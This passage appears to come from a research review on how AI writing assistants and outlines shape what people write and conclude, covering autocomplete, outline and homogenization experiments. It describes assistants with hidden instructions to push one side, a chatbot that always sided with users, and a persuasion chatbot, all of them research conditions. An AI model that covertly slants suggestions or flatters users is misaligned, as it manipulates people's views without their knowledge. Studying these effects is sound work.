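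Warnings have a similar, partial effect. When Fischhoff and colleagues asked students to consider how complete the tree was, the students assigned more failures to "all other problems", though still too few. A warning that something may be missing doesn't identify what is missing. Asking someone who is reviewing an AI's plan to check whether it is complete probably has the same weakness.

A more promising remedy is to ask for the same judgment under two breakdowns. In the outage example, the engineer said 0.35 with two categories and 0.20 with five. Dividing the 0.15 gap by 1/2 − 1/5 gives a *w* of 0.5, and substituting that into the formula gives the engineer's own support, 0.20. Real answers are noisier than this, and an engineer who remembers the earlier answer may repeat it. Giving each breakdown to a different colleague avoids that repetition, but some of the gap may then come from differences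 between the colleagues.

### What participants could not do

These experiments fall short of the definition of framing power in one important respect, because participants could not freely edit the breakdown. A student who thought of the starter motor could count it under "all other problems", which is a kind of content edit, but could not add a branch for it. Someone with an editable outline could add the heading, but it is uncertain whether they would, because the students' low figures for "all other problems" suggest that many never thought of the missing causes. The freedom to edit could matter a great deal for people who do notice the gap, as some of the mechanics did.

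The tasks also took only minutes. Participants gave a number, usually about something that didn't affect them, and never had to defend it. An analyst who spends a week on a report will come across evidence that doesn't fit the outline, and a colleague may ask about an option the outline left out. But the analyst also spends that week collecting evidence under the supplied headings. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether a structure's influence weakens or strengthens over time.

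### The flying club

One early case did involve a long discussion and a decision that people cared about. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* grew out of a flying club's vote on its aircraft fleet. Earlier meetings had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets down to a few hundred, and members disagreed strongly about the rest. The club was to decide by majority vote at a single meeting. Michael Levine and Charles Plott, who were members and had their own favourite, helped to write the agenda. They arranged its questions to lead to that fleet, and the club chose it.

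No second club voted on the same fleets with a different agenda, so the members might have chosen that fleet anyway. Levine and Plott therefore ran committees in the laboratory. They set how much each member would earn from each option, with different amounts for different members, so they knew everyone's preferences. When they varied the agenda, committees with the same options and preferences could make different choices solely because they voted on different questions.

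Each question on these agendas split the remaining options into two groups, and the vote eliminated one group, whereas the agenda in the vendor cycle only set the order in which options met in pairs. Members had to choose between groups that each contained several outcomes, and Levine and Plott assumed they used simple rules, such as voting for the group that contained their favourite option or against the group that contained the one they liked least.

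An option that would win every pairwise vote can lose because of how the agenda groups the options. For example, a club of five might have to choose between a fleet of small planes, a fleet of large planes and a mixed fleet. Two members rank them small, mixed, large; two rank them large, mixed, small; and the fifth ranks them mixed, small, large. The mixed fleet would beat either of the others by three votes to two. But if the agenda first asks whether all the planes should be the same size, and members vote for the group that contains their favourite, four say yes and the mixed fleet is eliminated. The small planes then beat the large ones. If the agenda had first asked whether to buy only large planes, three would have said no, and the mixed fleet would then have beaten the small planes.

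The trick fails if members look ahead. The two who favour large planes can work out that a yes to the first question leads to small planes, their last choice. If they vote no, the mixed fleet remains an option and wins. The trick would also fail if someone proposed voting on the fleets in pairs and the others agreed, because the mixed fleet beats each of the other two. Levine and Plott claimed control only "within a range of circumstances" and did not know the limits of that range.

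Some AI assistants ask questions of this sort before they write a plan. A team that wants to move its data might have to say whether it prefers one supplier or several before anyone has named a supplier. A team member who suspects that the answer will rule out a good option can ask to see the possible suppliers first, which takes less effort than rebuilding a finished plan.

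## Experiments on AI suggestions while writing

People who write with AI autocomplete can change every word, whereas the students who divided car failures among fixed branches could not add a branch of their own. Experiments on autocomplete therefore come closer to how people use AI at work. The researchers varied the content of the sentences that the AI suggested, but none of them tested suggested headings or outlines. The results are still relevant to structure, because a suggested sentence can introduce a topic that the writer had not planned to cover.

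### An assistant with an opinion

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had an autocomplete assistant that ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The researchers randomly assigned each of these writers an assistant with hidden instructions either to praise social media or to criticize it. When the writer paused for about a second and a half, a suggestion appeared in grey at the cursor. The writer could accept it word by word, ask for a different one or keep typing.

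Writers with an assistant that favoured social media were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that it is good, and those with a critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Convenience explains some of this, since the quickest writers moved furthest toward the assistant's view. But people who spent four to six minutes on their few sentences still moved about half as far as the quickest did. On average, writers with an assistant typed 63% of their sentences without any help and accepted only about 12% whole.

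People who wrote alone tended to open with the good points of social media and end with the bad ones. People with either assistant mostly kept this order, but their writing was more positive or more negative throughout.

### How a suggestion becomes the writer's own

For *Reactive Writers*, Advait Bhat and colleagues asked 19 people to do the same task with a favourable or a critical assistant. Each person then watched a replay of the session. The interviewer paused the replay at important moments, such as when a suggestion appeared or the writer accepted one, and asked what the writer had been thinking. Bhat and colleagues found three steps in the answers.

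In the first step, called attention capture, a suggestion appears just as the writer stops to think, so the writer reads it instead of thinking. One participant, a trained writer, complained that "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Reading suggestions also takes time. In the sessions that Jakesch and colleagues recorded in 2023, people with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner than people who wrote alone.

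The second step is agreement-governed inclusion, in which the writer decides whether to keep a suggestion by asking "do I agree with this?" rather than "what do I think?" The bar was often low. One person accepted suggestions because they "just kind of didn't contradict what I was going to say". Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but ended up covering fake news, mental health and harassment because the suggestions "weren't wrong". Each of these decisions was reasonable, since social media does have such problems, but together they produced a different post from the one the writer had planned.

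In the third step, post-hoc personalization, writers edit the content of the accepted text to fit their own voice and experience. One deleted "overall" from the suggestion "overall, social media is good for society" because they weren't sure that the benefits outweighed the harms. The same person accepted a general sentence about connecting people around the world, then supported it with a personal experience. The added text was sincere and entirely the writer's own, but it supported a point the AI had supplied. Another participant described their changes as "the same ideas, but just written differently".

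A suggestion could still influence people who rejected it. Two people disagreed with the suggestions they saw and wrote counterarguments, so the suggestions affected what they wrote about without changing their minds.

Most participants nevertheless felt in control. One noticed that they had moved away from a neutral position but didn't mind, because "I can always change it". Another denied being influenced, pointing out that they had rejected some of the suggestions. Both could reject any suggestion, but they could not choose which ideas the assistant offered, and they had no post written without its help to compare with their own.

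This kind of influence can also help. One person said they would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech without the suggestions, and both belong in a discussion of social media. Not everyone went along with the assistant, though. Three of the 19 experienced it mainly as an intrusion, and the trained writer typed fast to stop suggestions from appearing.

### Suggested topics in the session logs

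Interviews with 19 people can show how suggestions might steer a writer but not how often they do, so Bhat and colleagues analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment, 829 of them with an assistant. They used language models to sort the suggestions and the posts into 20 topics, such as addiction, privacy and news. Then they compared the topics each writer saw in the suggestions with those the writer covered.

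| How suggestions on a topic relate to the post | Whole post | Text the writer typed |
|---|---|---|
| Odds that the topic appears after at least one suggestion on it | 3.97 times as high | 1.65 times as high |
| Extra words on the topic for each suggestion | 4.43 | 1.95 |

Odds differ from probabilities. If a topic appears in 10% of posts when the assistant never suggests it, its odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 3.97 gives a probability of about 31%, and multiplying them by 1.65 gives about 15%.

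The right-hand column is more relevant to who sets the topics because it leaves out accepted text. The middle column includes that text, so anyone who accepts a sentence about addiction is counted as having written about addiction. The association is weaker without accepted text, but it is still there. Writers themselves typed slightly less than half of the 4.43 extra words associated with each suggestion.

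### Which came first

These figures have a serious weakness as evidence of influence, because autocomplete continues whatever the writer has already typed. Suppose a parent types "my son checks his phone all through dinner" and pauses, and the assistant continues with a sentence about addiction. The log then contains a suggestion about addiction and the parent's own words on the same topic, so it looks as if the assistant introduced the topic, although the parent chose it. The statistical models in *Reactive Writers* relate the topics in the suggestions to the topics in the text without adjusting for what the writer had typed before each suggestion.

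In early tests of the assistant that Jakesch and colleagues built, its suggestions followed the opinion of any writer who argued strongly against the side it was meant to support. To prevent this, they inserted a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Even then, 86% of the full sentences that the assistant suggested supported the intended side, compared with 62% of the suggestions that completed a sentence the writer had begun. The figures of 3.97, 1.65 and 1.95 therefore all include some influence of the writers on the assistant. Bhat and colleagues describe their work as "not strictly causal".

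Random assignment avoids much of this problem. Writers did not choose their assistant's opinion, so systematic differences between the groups must come from the assistant. Those with the critical assistant devoted more of their text to addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those with the favourable one wrote more about staying in touch with friends and connecting with people around the world. But someone who has started to attack social media will probably mention addiction even if no suggestion does. The comparison therefore shows that the assistants changed what people wrote about, but not whether they did so by suggesting topics or by shifting opinions.

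Poddar, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *AI Writing Assistants Influence Topic Choice in Self-Presentation*, separated the two by randomly assigning which topic the assistant favoured. They asked 200 people to introduce themselves to potential guests on a hospitality website. Each person wrote with an assistant based on GPT-2, an even older model, that the researchers had trained to favour hobbies, work or hospitality. The table gives the average number of words the 192 people in the analysis wrote on each topic.

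| Topic the assistant favoured | Words on hobbies | Words on work and education | Words on hospitality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbies | 19.6 | 5.6 | 37.5 |
| Work and education | 7.3 | 14.3 | 28.8 |
| Hospitality | 10.2 | 6.2 | 40.7 |

People wrote more than twice as much about hobbies with the hobbies assistant as with the work assistant, and the reverse held for work. The amount they wrote about hospitality varied less, probably because people introducing themselves to guests write about hospitality anyway. If outlines work the same way, a heading will make the most difference when it names something the writer would otherwise cover briefly or leave out.

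The effect also seems to go beyond the words people accepted. When Poddar and colleagues adjusted for how many words each person had accepted, people with the hobbies assistant still wrote about ten more words on hobbies than people with the work assistant. This is weaker evidence than the table because the number of accepted words depends on which assistant a person had, so adjusting for it loses some of the protection of random assignment. The researchers who sorted the text into topics also knew which assistant each person had used. And because nobody wrote without AI, the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the hobbies assistant drawing people toward hobbies and how much from the work assistant drawing them away.

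There is good evidence that suggestions change the topics people write about, but weaker evidence that this effect extends beyond the suggested words they accept. A cleaner test would show people a suggestion on a randomly chosen topic, disable the accept key, and count how often they then wrote about that topic.

### What writers believed afterwards

Writers can cover different topics without reaching a different conclusion. Jakesch and colleagues also surveyed the writers after the task, and 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. This gap doesn't measure how strongly framing affects opinions, because the suggestions gave one group arguments that the other never saw.

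Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues later tested whether the arguments alone could explain such a shift. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes their two experiments with 2,582 people. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. One group wrote alone, a second used an autocomplete assistant that favoured the tests, and a third read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without help. On a five-point scale, people with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those who wrote alone. The assistant also had a stronger effect than the list.

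New information is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. People saw the list once, before they started, while the assistant's suggestions kept appearing as they wrote and fitted what they had just typed. The experiment shows that the way writers receive arguments matters, but not which of these differences is responsible.

Attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggested words. This group was self-selected, so it may have differed from the control group to begin with. Still, the finding fits evidence from the replay interviews that even rejected suggestions affected what people wrote next.

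In the second experiment, 1,097 people each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had measured each person's opinion weeks earlier, so they could track individual changes. People who wrote with a one-sided assistant shifted their opinions toward its position, while those who wrote alone did not change theirs.

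Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify why opinions shifted, but offered three possible explanations. People may adjust their opinion to match what they have just written, they may infer their opinion from what they wrote, or arguments for one side may come to mind more easily after they have spent time with them. The third would most easily explain a shift among people who accepted none of the suggestions, although the first two could also apply if those people wrote a more one-sided essay in their own words. Nobody knows yet how long the shifts last.

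It is hard to tell from these experiments how large the effects are in ordinary use. The researchers deliberately made the assistants one-sided, and most commercial assistants are probably less so. The models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, are also old. Today's models write more fluently, which might make their suggestions more persuasive, but they also follow a writer's intentions better, which might keep the suggestions closer to what the writer wanted. People also use real assistants every day rather than for five minutes. The four papers are not independent confirmations, because Maurice Jakesch and Mor Naaman co-wrote all of them and the session logs come from the 2023 experiment.

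### Warnings

Most writers in the 2023 experiment did not notice that the assistant was one-sided, though they might have corrected for it if they had. Only 10% of those whose own view matched the assistant's thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* quotes Naaman saying "nothing helped". Williams-Ceci had expected the warning to work because similar warnings had reduced the effects of misinformation. She wondered whether people need to see the warning alongside the suggestions.

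An experiment with chatbots gives some reason to doubt that this would be enough. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner throughout, warning that the chatbot might agree with them "even when you are wrong". They trusted the chatbot less and found it less objective than people who saw no banner. But they were about as convinced that they had been right, and no more willing to make amends, though the data don't rule out a small effect.

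Warnings can work, however. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Some first read a short notice that such systems can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. The notice roughly halved the change in their attitudes. In the second of two experiments, some people also learned which side the chatbot would argue for, but this gave no detectable extra protection.

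The difference may arise because warnings help when there is an argument to resist. The chatbot that Orchinik and Rand used mostly argued against what people already thought, so a warned participant could start doubting its claims. People using autocomplete mostly accept sentences they agree with, and the flattering chatbot told people what they wanted to hear. In both cases, a warned user may look for something false and find nothing. This explanation is speculative because the studies also differed in topics, models and the wording of warnings. If it is right, warnings should do little against a slanted outline, which makes no claim to doubt. Asking students to consider whether a fault tree was complete helped somewhat, perhaps because it directed them to what was missing rather than to what might be false.

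### From suggested sentences to outlines

Bhat and colleagues compare the assistant's role to that of the press. Research on agenda-setting has found that when news organizations make an issue prominent, the public comes to see it as important. The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote that the press often fails to tell people what to think but succeeds in telling them "what to think about". Both the press and the assistant have less control than the agenda setter in Romer and Rosenthal's model, because newspaper readers are still free to think about other things and writers to type whatever they like.

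The comparison with news fits the people who rejected the assistant's opinions but still wrote about its topics. It fits the attitude surveys less well, because there the assistants also affected what people thought. Another difference is that a newspaper prints the same front page for all its readers, while autocomplete changes with each sentence the writer types. An AI outline falls in between, since it responds to the user's first request and then stays the same until someone changes it.

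In a post of five or six sentences, a new topic amounts to a new part, so the topic experiments show that suggested content can change which parts a text has, even when nobody proposes a structure. They did not test whether a proposed structure changes what people conclude, which is the claim that matters for outlines. In the 2023 posts, the assistants left the usual order of good points and then bad points intact, so some habits of organization may be hard to change with single-sentence suggestions.

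The way people edit probably carries over better from sentences to plans. Someone who deletes "overall" from a suggested sentence but keeps its claim may also change the heading "migration timeline" to "when to switch" without asking whether to switch at all. In *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, Requarth (2026) argues that a person can reject every suggestion and still come away thinking about different questions. Experts can tell when a suggestion is wrong, but noticing that their own view of the problem has changed is a separate skill. Requarth adds that nobody has yet tracked scientists who use AI in their own field to see whether their thinking shifts in this way.

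These results don't establish how strongly an outline influences a writer, or even whether it has more or less influence than suggestions made during writing. An outline usually arrives once, before the writer begins, and doesn't interrupt anyone mid-sentence. In this it resembles the list of arguments, which had the weaker effect in the standardized testing experiment. But unlike the list, which disappears from view, an outline stays in the document while the writer adds evidence and examples under each heading. That resembles the third step in the interviews, where people made the AI's ideas their own by adding to them. Experiments in which the AI supplies only an outline or key points can help show which resemblance matters more.

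## Experiments in which AI supplies only an outline or key points

Few experiments separate the structure an AI proposes from the sentences it writes. The closest is *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, in which Vitor Welzel and Nicholas Vincent asked 47 people to read O. Henry's short story "After Twenty Years". In the story, Bob returns to the site of an old restaurant to keep a twenty-year-old promise to meet his friend Jimmy, who is now a policeman and realizes that Bob is a wanted man.

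Each participant completed two tasks, one with AI help and one without. In the analytical task, participants judged whether Bob was wise to wait, and those with AI help received a complete answer. In the creative task, they rewrote the final scene from Jimmy's point of view, and those with AI help received a five-step outline. The steps ran from Jimmy's emotions on arrival to "choosing duty with compassion" and his lasting feelings, with a note on what to focus on.

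Welzel and Vincent then scored how closely each response resembled the AI's suggestion. They also scored the responses of people who had not seen the suggestion, because any two texts about the same story will overlap somewhat. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Similarity to the suggestion | Full answer: unseen / seen | Outline: unseen / seen |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 0.104 / 0.128* | 0.082 / 0.087 |
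| "Structural" similarity | 0.035 / 0.061* | 0.015 / 0.021 |
| Meaning | 0.670 / 0.707 | 0.615 / 0.643 |
| Positive or negative tone | 0.070 / 0.147* | 0.011 / 0.036* |

The full answer raised three of the four scores, while the outline raised only one. But people who saw the outline were more likely to say they had used it. The published averages imply that 22 of the 23 people who saw the outline reported using it, compared with 15 of the 24 who saw the full answer. Across both tasks, 10 of these 37 responses mentioned wording, while 22 said the suggestion gave direction. An influence on where the text was going is one the scores could easily miss.

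### What the scores can miss

The experiment can't show whether the outline had less influence because it was an outline. Nobody received an outline for the analytical task or a full answer for the creative one, and people may borrow less when they write fiction, whatever help they get. Welzel and Vincent acknowledge this problem. The instructions for the creative task also told people to begin with Jimmy's arrival and show how he takes in the truth about Bob. This covers most of the outline's first three steps, so the outline had little structure left to add.

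The measures also favour the full answer. "Structural" similarity here compares words together with their grammatical classes, not the parts of a text or their order, so shuffling the paragraphs would hardly change it. A writer could follow all five steps in order and share few words with the outline, since a scene about recognition need not contain the word "recognition". The outline has fewer than 50 different words, so even a scene that used all of them would score below a third on shared words if it contained 150 different words.

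Similarity of meaning rose by 0.45 standard deviations with the outline and 0.34 with the full answer. Neither rise was statistically significant, but tests on groups this small will miss effects of that size more often than not, so the results for meaning are less one-sided than significance alone suggests.

To test *IdeaLens* (2026), a tool for detecting AI ideas in long texts, its developers had an AI model write 500-word stories and reduced each to an outline. Seventeen computer science students and academics then wrote 50 stories from the outlines without seeing the originals. Their stories averaged 837 words, compared with 502 for the AI's. A measure of shared wording would credit most of that prose to the writers, although the AI had supplied the plot. Because the writers were asked to work from the outlines, the stories don't show how closely people follow an outline when they are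 free to drop it.

### Who writes the outline

Another approach is to let the person write the outline and see how much the AI still contributes. Earlier, Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues (2024) varied the amount of AI text instead. In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration*, 131 people wrote argumentative texts without AI, with suggestions for the next sentence, and with suggestions for the next paragraph. Paragraph suggestions improved quality and productivity but somewhat reduced writers' sense of ownership, while sentence suggestions brought no significant gain. The researchers called the paragraph suggestions "high scaffolding", but they meant more text, and no participant received an outline.

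In *From Planning to Revision*, Gero, Long and colleagues (2026) assigned 253 people to write a short essay with no AI, with AI help in planning, with an AI draft based on their own outline, or with AI help in revising. People who received the draft credited the AI with 56.9% of the text and 26.9% of the ideas, according to *Write the bad first draft yourself*, an online guide that draws on the study. The planning and revision groups credited it with 11% to 16% of the ideas.

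Writing their own outline therefore didn't keep the AI's ideas out. A heading such as "cost" doesn't show whether cost counts for or against a proposal, so whoever writes the paragraph decides. The office manager could guarantee a section on repair by writing the options outline without AI, but an AI draft could still fill that section with reasons not to repair.

This is some of the best evidence that content can matter more than structure, but it is limited. The percentages are the writers' own estimates for an essay of 200 to 300 words with no stakes. It is also hard to tell from a share of ideas how much each idea mattered. Someone might credit the AI with 10% of the ideas because it suggested a single heading, even though that heading might have determined the essay's argument. *From Planning to Revision* also reports that people often ignored the planning suggestions. Many AI tools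 start by putting an outline in the document, and replacing that outline takes more effort than ignoring a suggestion.

The AI drafts did lead to better essays, scoring 7.27 out of 9, compared with 5.69 without AI and 5.85 with AI help in planning. According to *Write the bad first draft yourself*, people changed the AI's drafts more than others changed their own prose, yet roughly nine in ten of the AI's five-word sequences remained.

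*Designing Human and Generative AI Collaboration* (Hosanagar and Ahn, 2024) describes a classroom experiment that kept the drafting the same and changed who did the planning. In it, 285 students wrote a 1,000-word story without AI one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 the next. On the second day, some students came up with the idea and the outline themselves, then approved or rejected what the AI drafted. Others could only approve or reject the AI's work at every stage, including the idea and the outline. The rest worked with the AI throughout. The table shows how similar the stories in each group were to one another.

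| Who supplied the idea and outline | Who drafted | Similarity of genre | Similarity of story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student (first day, no AI) | Student | 0.532 | 0.647 |
| Student | AI | 0.533 | 0.710 |
| Student and AI together | Student and AI together | 0.527 | 0.743 |
| AI | AI | 0.592 | 0.779 |

The most useful comparison is between the second and fourth rows, because the AI drafted the stories in both and students were randomly assigned to plan their own or have the AI do it. When the AI also planned, the stories had more genres in common, and their similarity to one another rose about twice as far above the first-day level. Independent readers also rated them about a third of a point lower on a seven-point scale. Students who had done well on the first day lost the most when the AI did the planning.

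Who plans a story therefore affects the result even when an AI writes every sentence. But Hosanagar and Ahn changed the idea and the outline together, so the effect may come more from a story's premise than from its outline. Students who planned with the AI also kept their variety of genres, which suggests that sharing the planning can be enough to preserve that variety.

An outline can also help writers resist AI wording. *Supporting learner agency in collaborative writing with generative AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which 52 university students wrote an argumentative text with AI suggestions and a display of how similar their text was to the AI's. The half who also had an argument outline in the interface produced final texts that were less similar to the AI's. In interviews, students said the outline helped them write independently and choose suggestions that fitted their goals.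 With 26 students per group, the size of the benefit is uncertain, and texts that differ in wording could again share a plan.

Who writes a plan may also affect whether people act on it. *Write the bad first draft yourself* describes an experiment in which people either wrote personal goals from their own reflections or retyped goals that an AI had written from those reflections. The AI's goals were of much higher quality. Two weeks later, 72.8% of those who had written their own goals had acted on at least two of them, compared with 46.6% of those who had retyped the AI's. A manager who accepts an AI's plan for replacing the invoicing software may likewise be slower to carry it out. The plan would then have less influence on what the office does, even if it had completely shaped the memo.

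### Early and late help

People who form their own view before seeing an AI's outline can compare the two, so delaying the AI might reduce its influence. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in an experiment with 60 people. Those who used a language model from the start produced fewer original ideas and had less confidence in their own creativity than those who first thought alone.

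In a larger experiment, *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) asked 398 people to write at least 200 words on the four-day working week. Everyone received the same four source summaries, two favourable and two critical. One group wrote alone, and another had a standard chatbot from the start. A third group could discuss the task with an AI tutor, but could switch to the standard chatbot only once their draft contained a position and a supporting argument. A fourth group could switch after a delay copied from someone in the third group, regardless of what they had done.

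AI text made up 47% of the average essay in the group with immediate access, 27% in the group that had to take a position first, and 25% in the group with the copied delay. The delay itself may therefore explain the reduction, but the comparison is imperfect because the researchers recruited the fourth group later and 34 of its 94 members submitted their essays without ever getting the standard chatbot.

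Essays with less AI text were no more varied. The spread of meaning within each group was almost the same, at 0.187 or 0.188 with AI and 0.179 without it, compared with 0.065 for 100 essays that an AI wrote alone. But on the main dimension on which the essays differed, those written with immediate access were closer to the AI's own essays than the position-first group's were. People can apparently borrow a lot of AI text and still produce a varied set of essays, although the average essay moves somewhat toward the AI's.

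Taking a position first may also have had a drawback, as writers who did so included fewer counterclaims than those with immediate AI access. They may have looked for fewer objections because they had committed to a view, or the standard chatbot may have supplied more. In either case, early AI help could have broadened what writers considered.

The delay applied only to the AI's finished text. The position-first group could discuss ideas with the tutor from the beginning, and they sent it 81% of their prompts. Fewer than half of those who gained access to the standard chatbot used it. The tutor may have influenced their plans well before any AI prose appeared. Su and colleagues measured wording, meaning and the parts of the argument, but not which side each essay took.

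The best time to get AI help probably depends on the deadline. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave people access to a language model early, late, throughout or not at all, with either enough time or too little. As Su and colleagues summarize the results, early access supported critical thinking under time pressure but could impair it when people had enough time. A manager may do better to start from an AI outline when a memo is due in an hour, and to think first when it is due in a week.

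### Ideas or wording

One experiment seems to count against the importance of early AI ideas. Atzori, Corazzini and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction in Creative Tasks*, asked 360 people in a Venice laboratory to write about 150 words on what they would create if they could make something just by thinking. Of the participants, 212 had access to ChatGPT. Four outside readers rated each text's creativity from 1 to 10.

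The researchers divided the benefit of asking ChatGPT for an idea into two paths. On the indirect path, people who ask for an idea go on to use more of the AI's language, and texts with more of that language score higher. The direct path covers everything else, including the value of the idea itself. In the version of the model that adjusts for text length and personal characteristics, asking for an idea raised overlap with the AI's text by 0.303 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each full unit of overlap went with a score 0.848 points higher, so the indirect effect is

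0.303 × 0.848 ≈ 0.26 points

The direct effect was 0.19 points and not statistically significant. Atzori and colleagues call it negligible and conclude that ideas helped mainly by leading people to use more AI text. If that also held for outlines, a heading would matter mainly because of the AI sentences people later put under it.

The estimates are too imprecise to settle this. Given the margin of error, the direct effect could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.65, so it could be larger than the indirect effect. The indirect effect also narrowly misses significance in this version of the model. The experiment randomly assigned access to ChatGPT, but participants chose whether to ask it for an idea, so those who asked may have differed from the others in ways that affected their scores.

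The measure of overlap also does not separate ideas from wording, and it gives extra weight to distinctive words. If ChatGPT suggests a machine that turns seawater into drinking water, a writer who adopts the idea will need the words "machine", "seawater" and "drinking", even if they write every sentence themselves. The measure then counts at least part of the borrowed idea as borrowed language.

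Most importantly, a creativity score measures performance, not what someone concluded. A text proposing the water machine and another proposing a cure for loneliness might both score 7. If an AI moved half of the writers from the second idea to the first, the average score would stay the same, even though the AI had greatly influenced what people proposed. Similarly, a memo can be equally well argued whether it recommends buying new software or repairing the old.

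### The missing experiment

A direct test of how much an outline's framing affects people's conclusions would give participants the same facts, randomly assign them outlines, let them edit freely and record what they conclude. None of the experiments above does all four. The four-day-week experiment is the closest model for such a test because all participants wrote from the same balanced sources, but it varied their access to AI text rather than the outline.

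The invoicing memo would suit such a test. All participants would receive the manager's folder, and each would start from the vendor outline, the options outline or a blank page. The headings should contain no verdicts, which rules out steps like "choosing duty with compassion". Participants would need to be free to add, delete and reorder headings or discard the outline, and they should get no reward for keeping it.

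The experimenters could prevent the AI from adding arguments later by borrowing a restriction from *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-Efficacy* (2026). One group in that study could use ChatGPT only for ideas and had to write all the text themselves; the instructions barred ChatGPT from drafting complete sentences. In the memo experiment, the AI could supply only the headings. Two more groups could receive full AI drafts, one group for each outline. Comparing headings with full drafts on the same task would avoid the main flaw in the short-story experiment.

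The heading "repair" might work only as a reminder, even with the contractor's quote in the folder. To check, the experimenters could give half of the people in each group a shuffled list of possible actions, including repair and outsourcing. Only half should see the list because it is also a kind of structure. If the gap between the two outline groups disappeared among people with the list, the headings had probably worked as reminders. If the gap remained, the outlines' arrangement would be the more likely cause.

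The main outcome would be each writer's recommendation, which the experimenters should measure in two ways. Readers who don't know which outline the writer started from could classify each memo with its headings removed. The writers could also say privately what they would do if the decision were theirs. The two measures might differ if, for example, someone recommended vendor B because the outline asked for a vendor but still believed that repair was the better choice.

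The experiment would need more people than most of those above. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two proportions *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people. The invented gap between 70% and 45% of managers recommending new software would take 58 people per group. A gap between 55% and 45% would take nearly 390. Groups of about 100, like those in the four-day-week experiment, would usually detect a difference of 20 percentage points and miss one of 10. An effect of 10 points could still change many decisions if thousands of offices relied on the same assistant.

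## Measurements of similarity across AI-assisted texts

If many offices write memos with the same AI assistant, its influence may be easier to see across all the memos than in any one of them. Researchers who study homogenization therefore compare texts by many people and check whether those written with AI resemble one another more than those written without it.

### From texts to numbers

The usual method turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Real embeddings can contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose three managers write invoicing memos without AI, and we count the sentences about buying software and the sentences about repairing it. The memos come out as (10, 0), (8, 6) and (0, 10). The cosine similarity of two memos *a* and *b* is

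(*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

where |*a*| is the length of the vector, √(*a*₁² + *a*₂²). Every length here is 10, so the three pairs score 0.8, 0 and 0.6, for an average of 0.47.

Three other managers write with an AI assistant and produce (10, 0), (8, 6) and (6, 8). Their pairs score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.96, averaging 0.79. With random assignment and many more managers, a gap like this would show that the assistant made the memos more alike. But the last manager still wrote more about repair than buying, and may well have recommended repair.

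### Shared structure, different words

Two memos can both discuss the vendor, then the timeline, then the risks, yet share few phrases and recommend different products. Two others can contain the same paragraph about crashes but use it to argue for different decisions, one for replacing the software and the other for repairing it. An embedding combines subject, wording and style, so a high similarity score doesn't show which of these the texts share, and it is a poor measure of whether their parts come in the same order.

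One way around this is to use several measures. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) had 200 people write short stories and 400 write sales pitches for a camera. Half of the participants could use a chatbot freely. The chatbot's first drafts were very similar, and many of its stories opened with someone waking up. People then edited the drafts heavily. The final AI-assisted stories overlapped in wording no more than stories by people working alone, but they were still more alike on most embedding measures.

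Jo and Raghavan conclude that editing varied the phrasing but left deeper narrative structure and style similar. This would fit the tendency to edit content before structure. However, they did not compare the order of events directly, so the remaining similarity could come from style or subject matter. The story writers had also spent up to five minutes planning without AI, so making their own plans did not fully prevent their stories from being similar.

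### A starting idea from an AI

In an early experiment, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people in the UK to write an eight-sentence adventure story set at sea, in a jungle or on another planet. One group wrote without AI, a second could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Participants could not paste the ideas into their stories. A three-sentence idea can set both the events of a story and their order, so the experiment varied content and structure together.

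Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI. The table shows how the two AI groups differed from people who wrote alone.

| Measure | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.4% higher | 8.1% higher |
| Usefulness (suitable for the audience and publishable) | 3.7% higher | 9.0% higher |
| Similarity to the group's other stories, from 0 to 100 | 0.87 points higher | 0.72 points higher |

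The increase in similarity is about a tenth of the 8.1-point range in scores among stories by people working alone. Having five ideas to choose from did little to reduce this increase. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains from using AI but the stories as a group become less varied. The gains were largest for the least creative writers and close to zero for the most creative.

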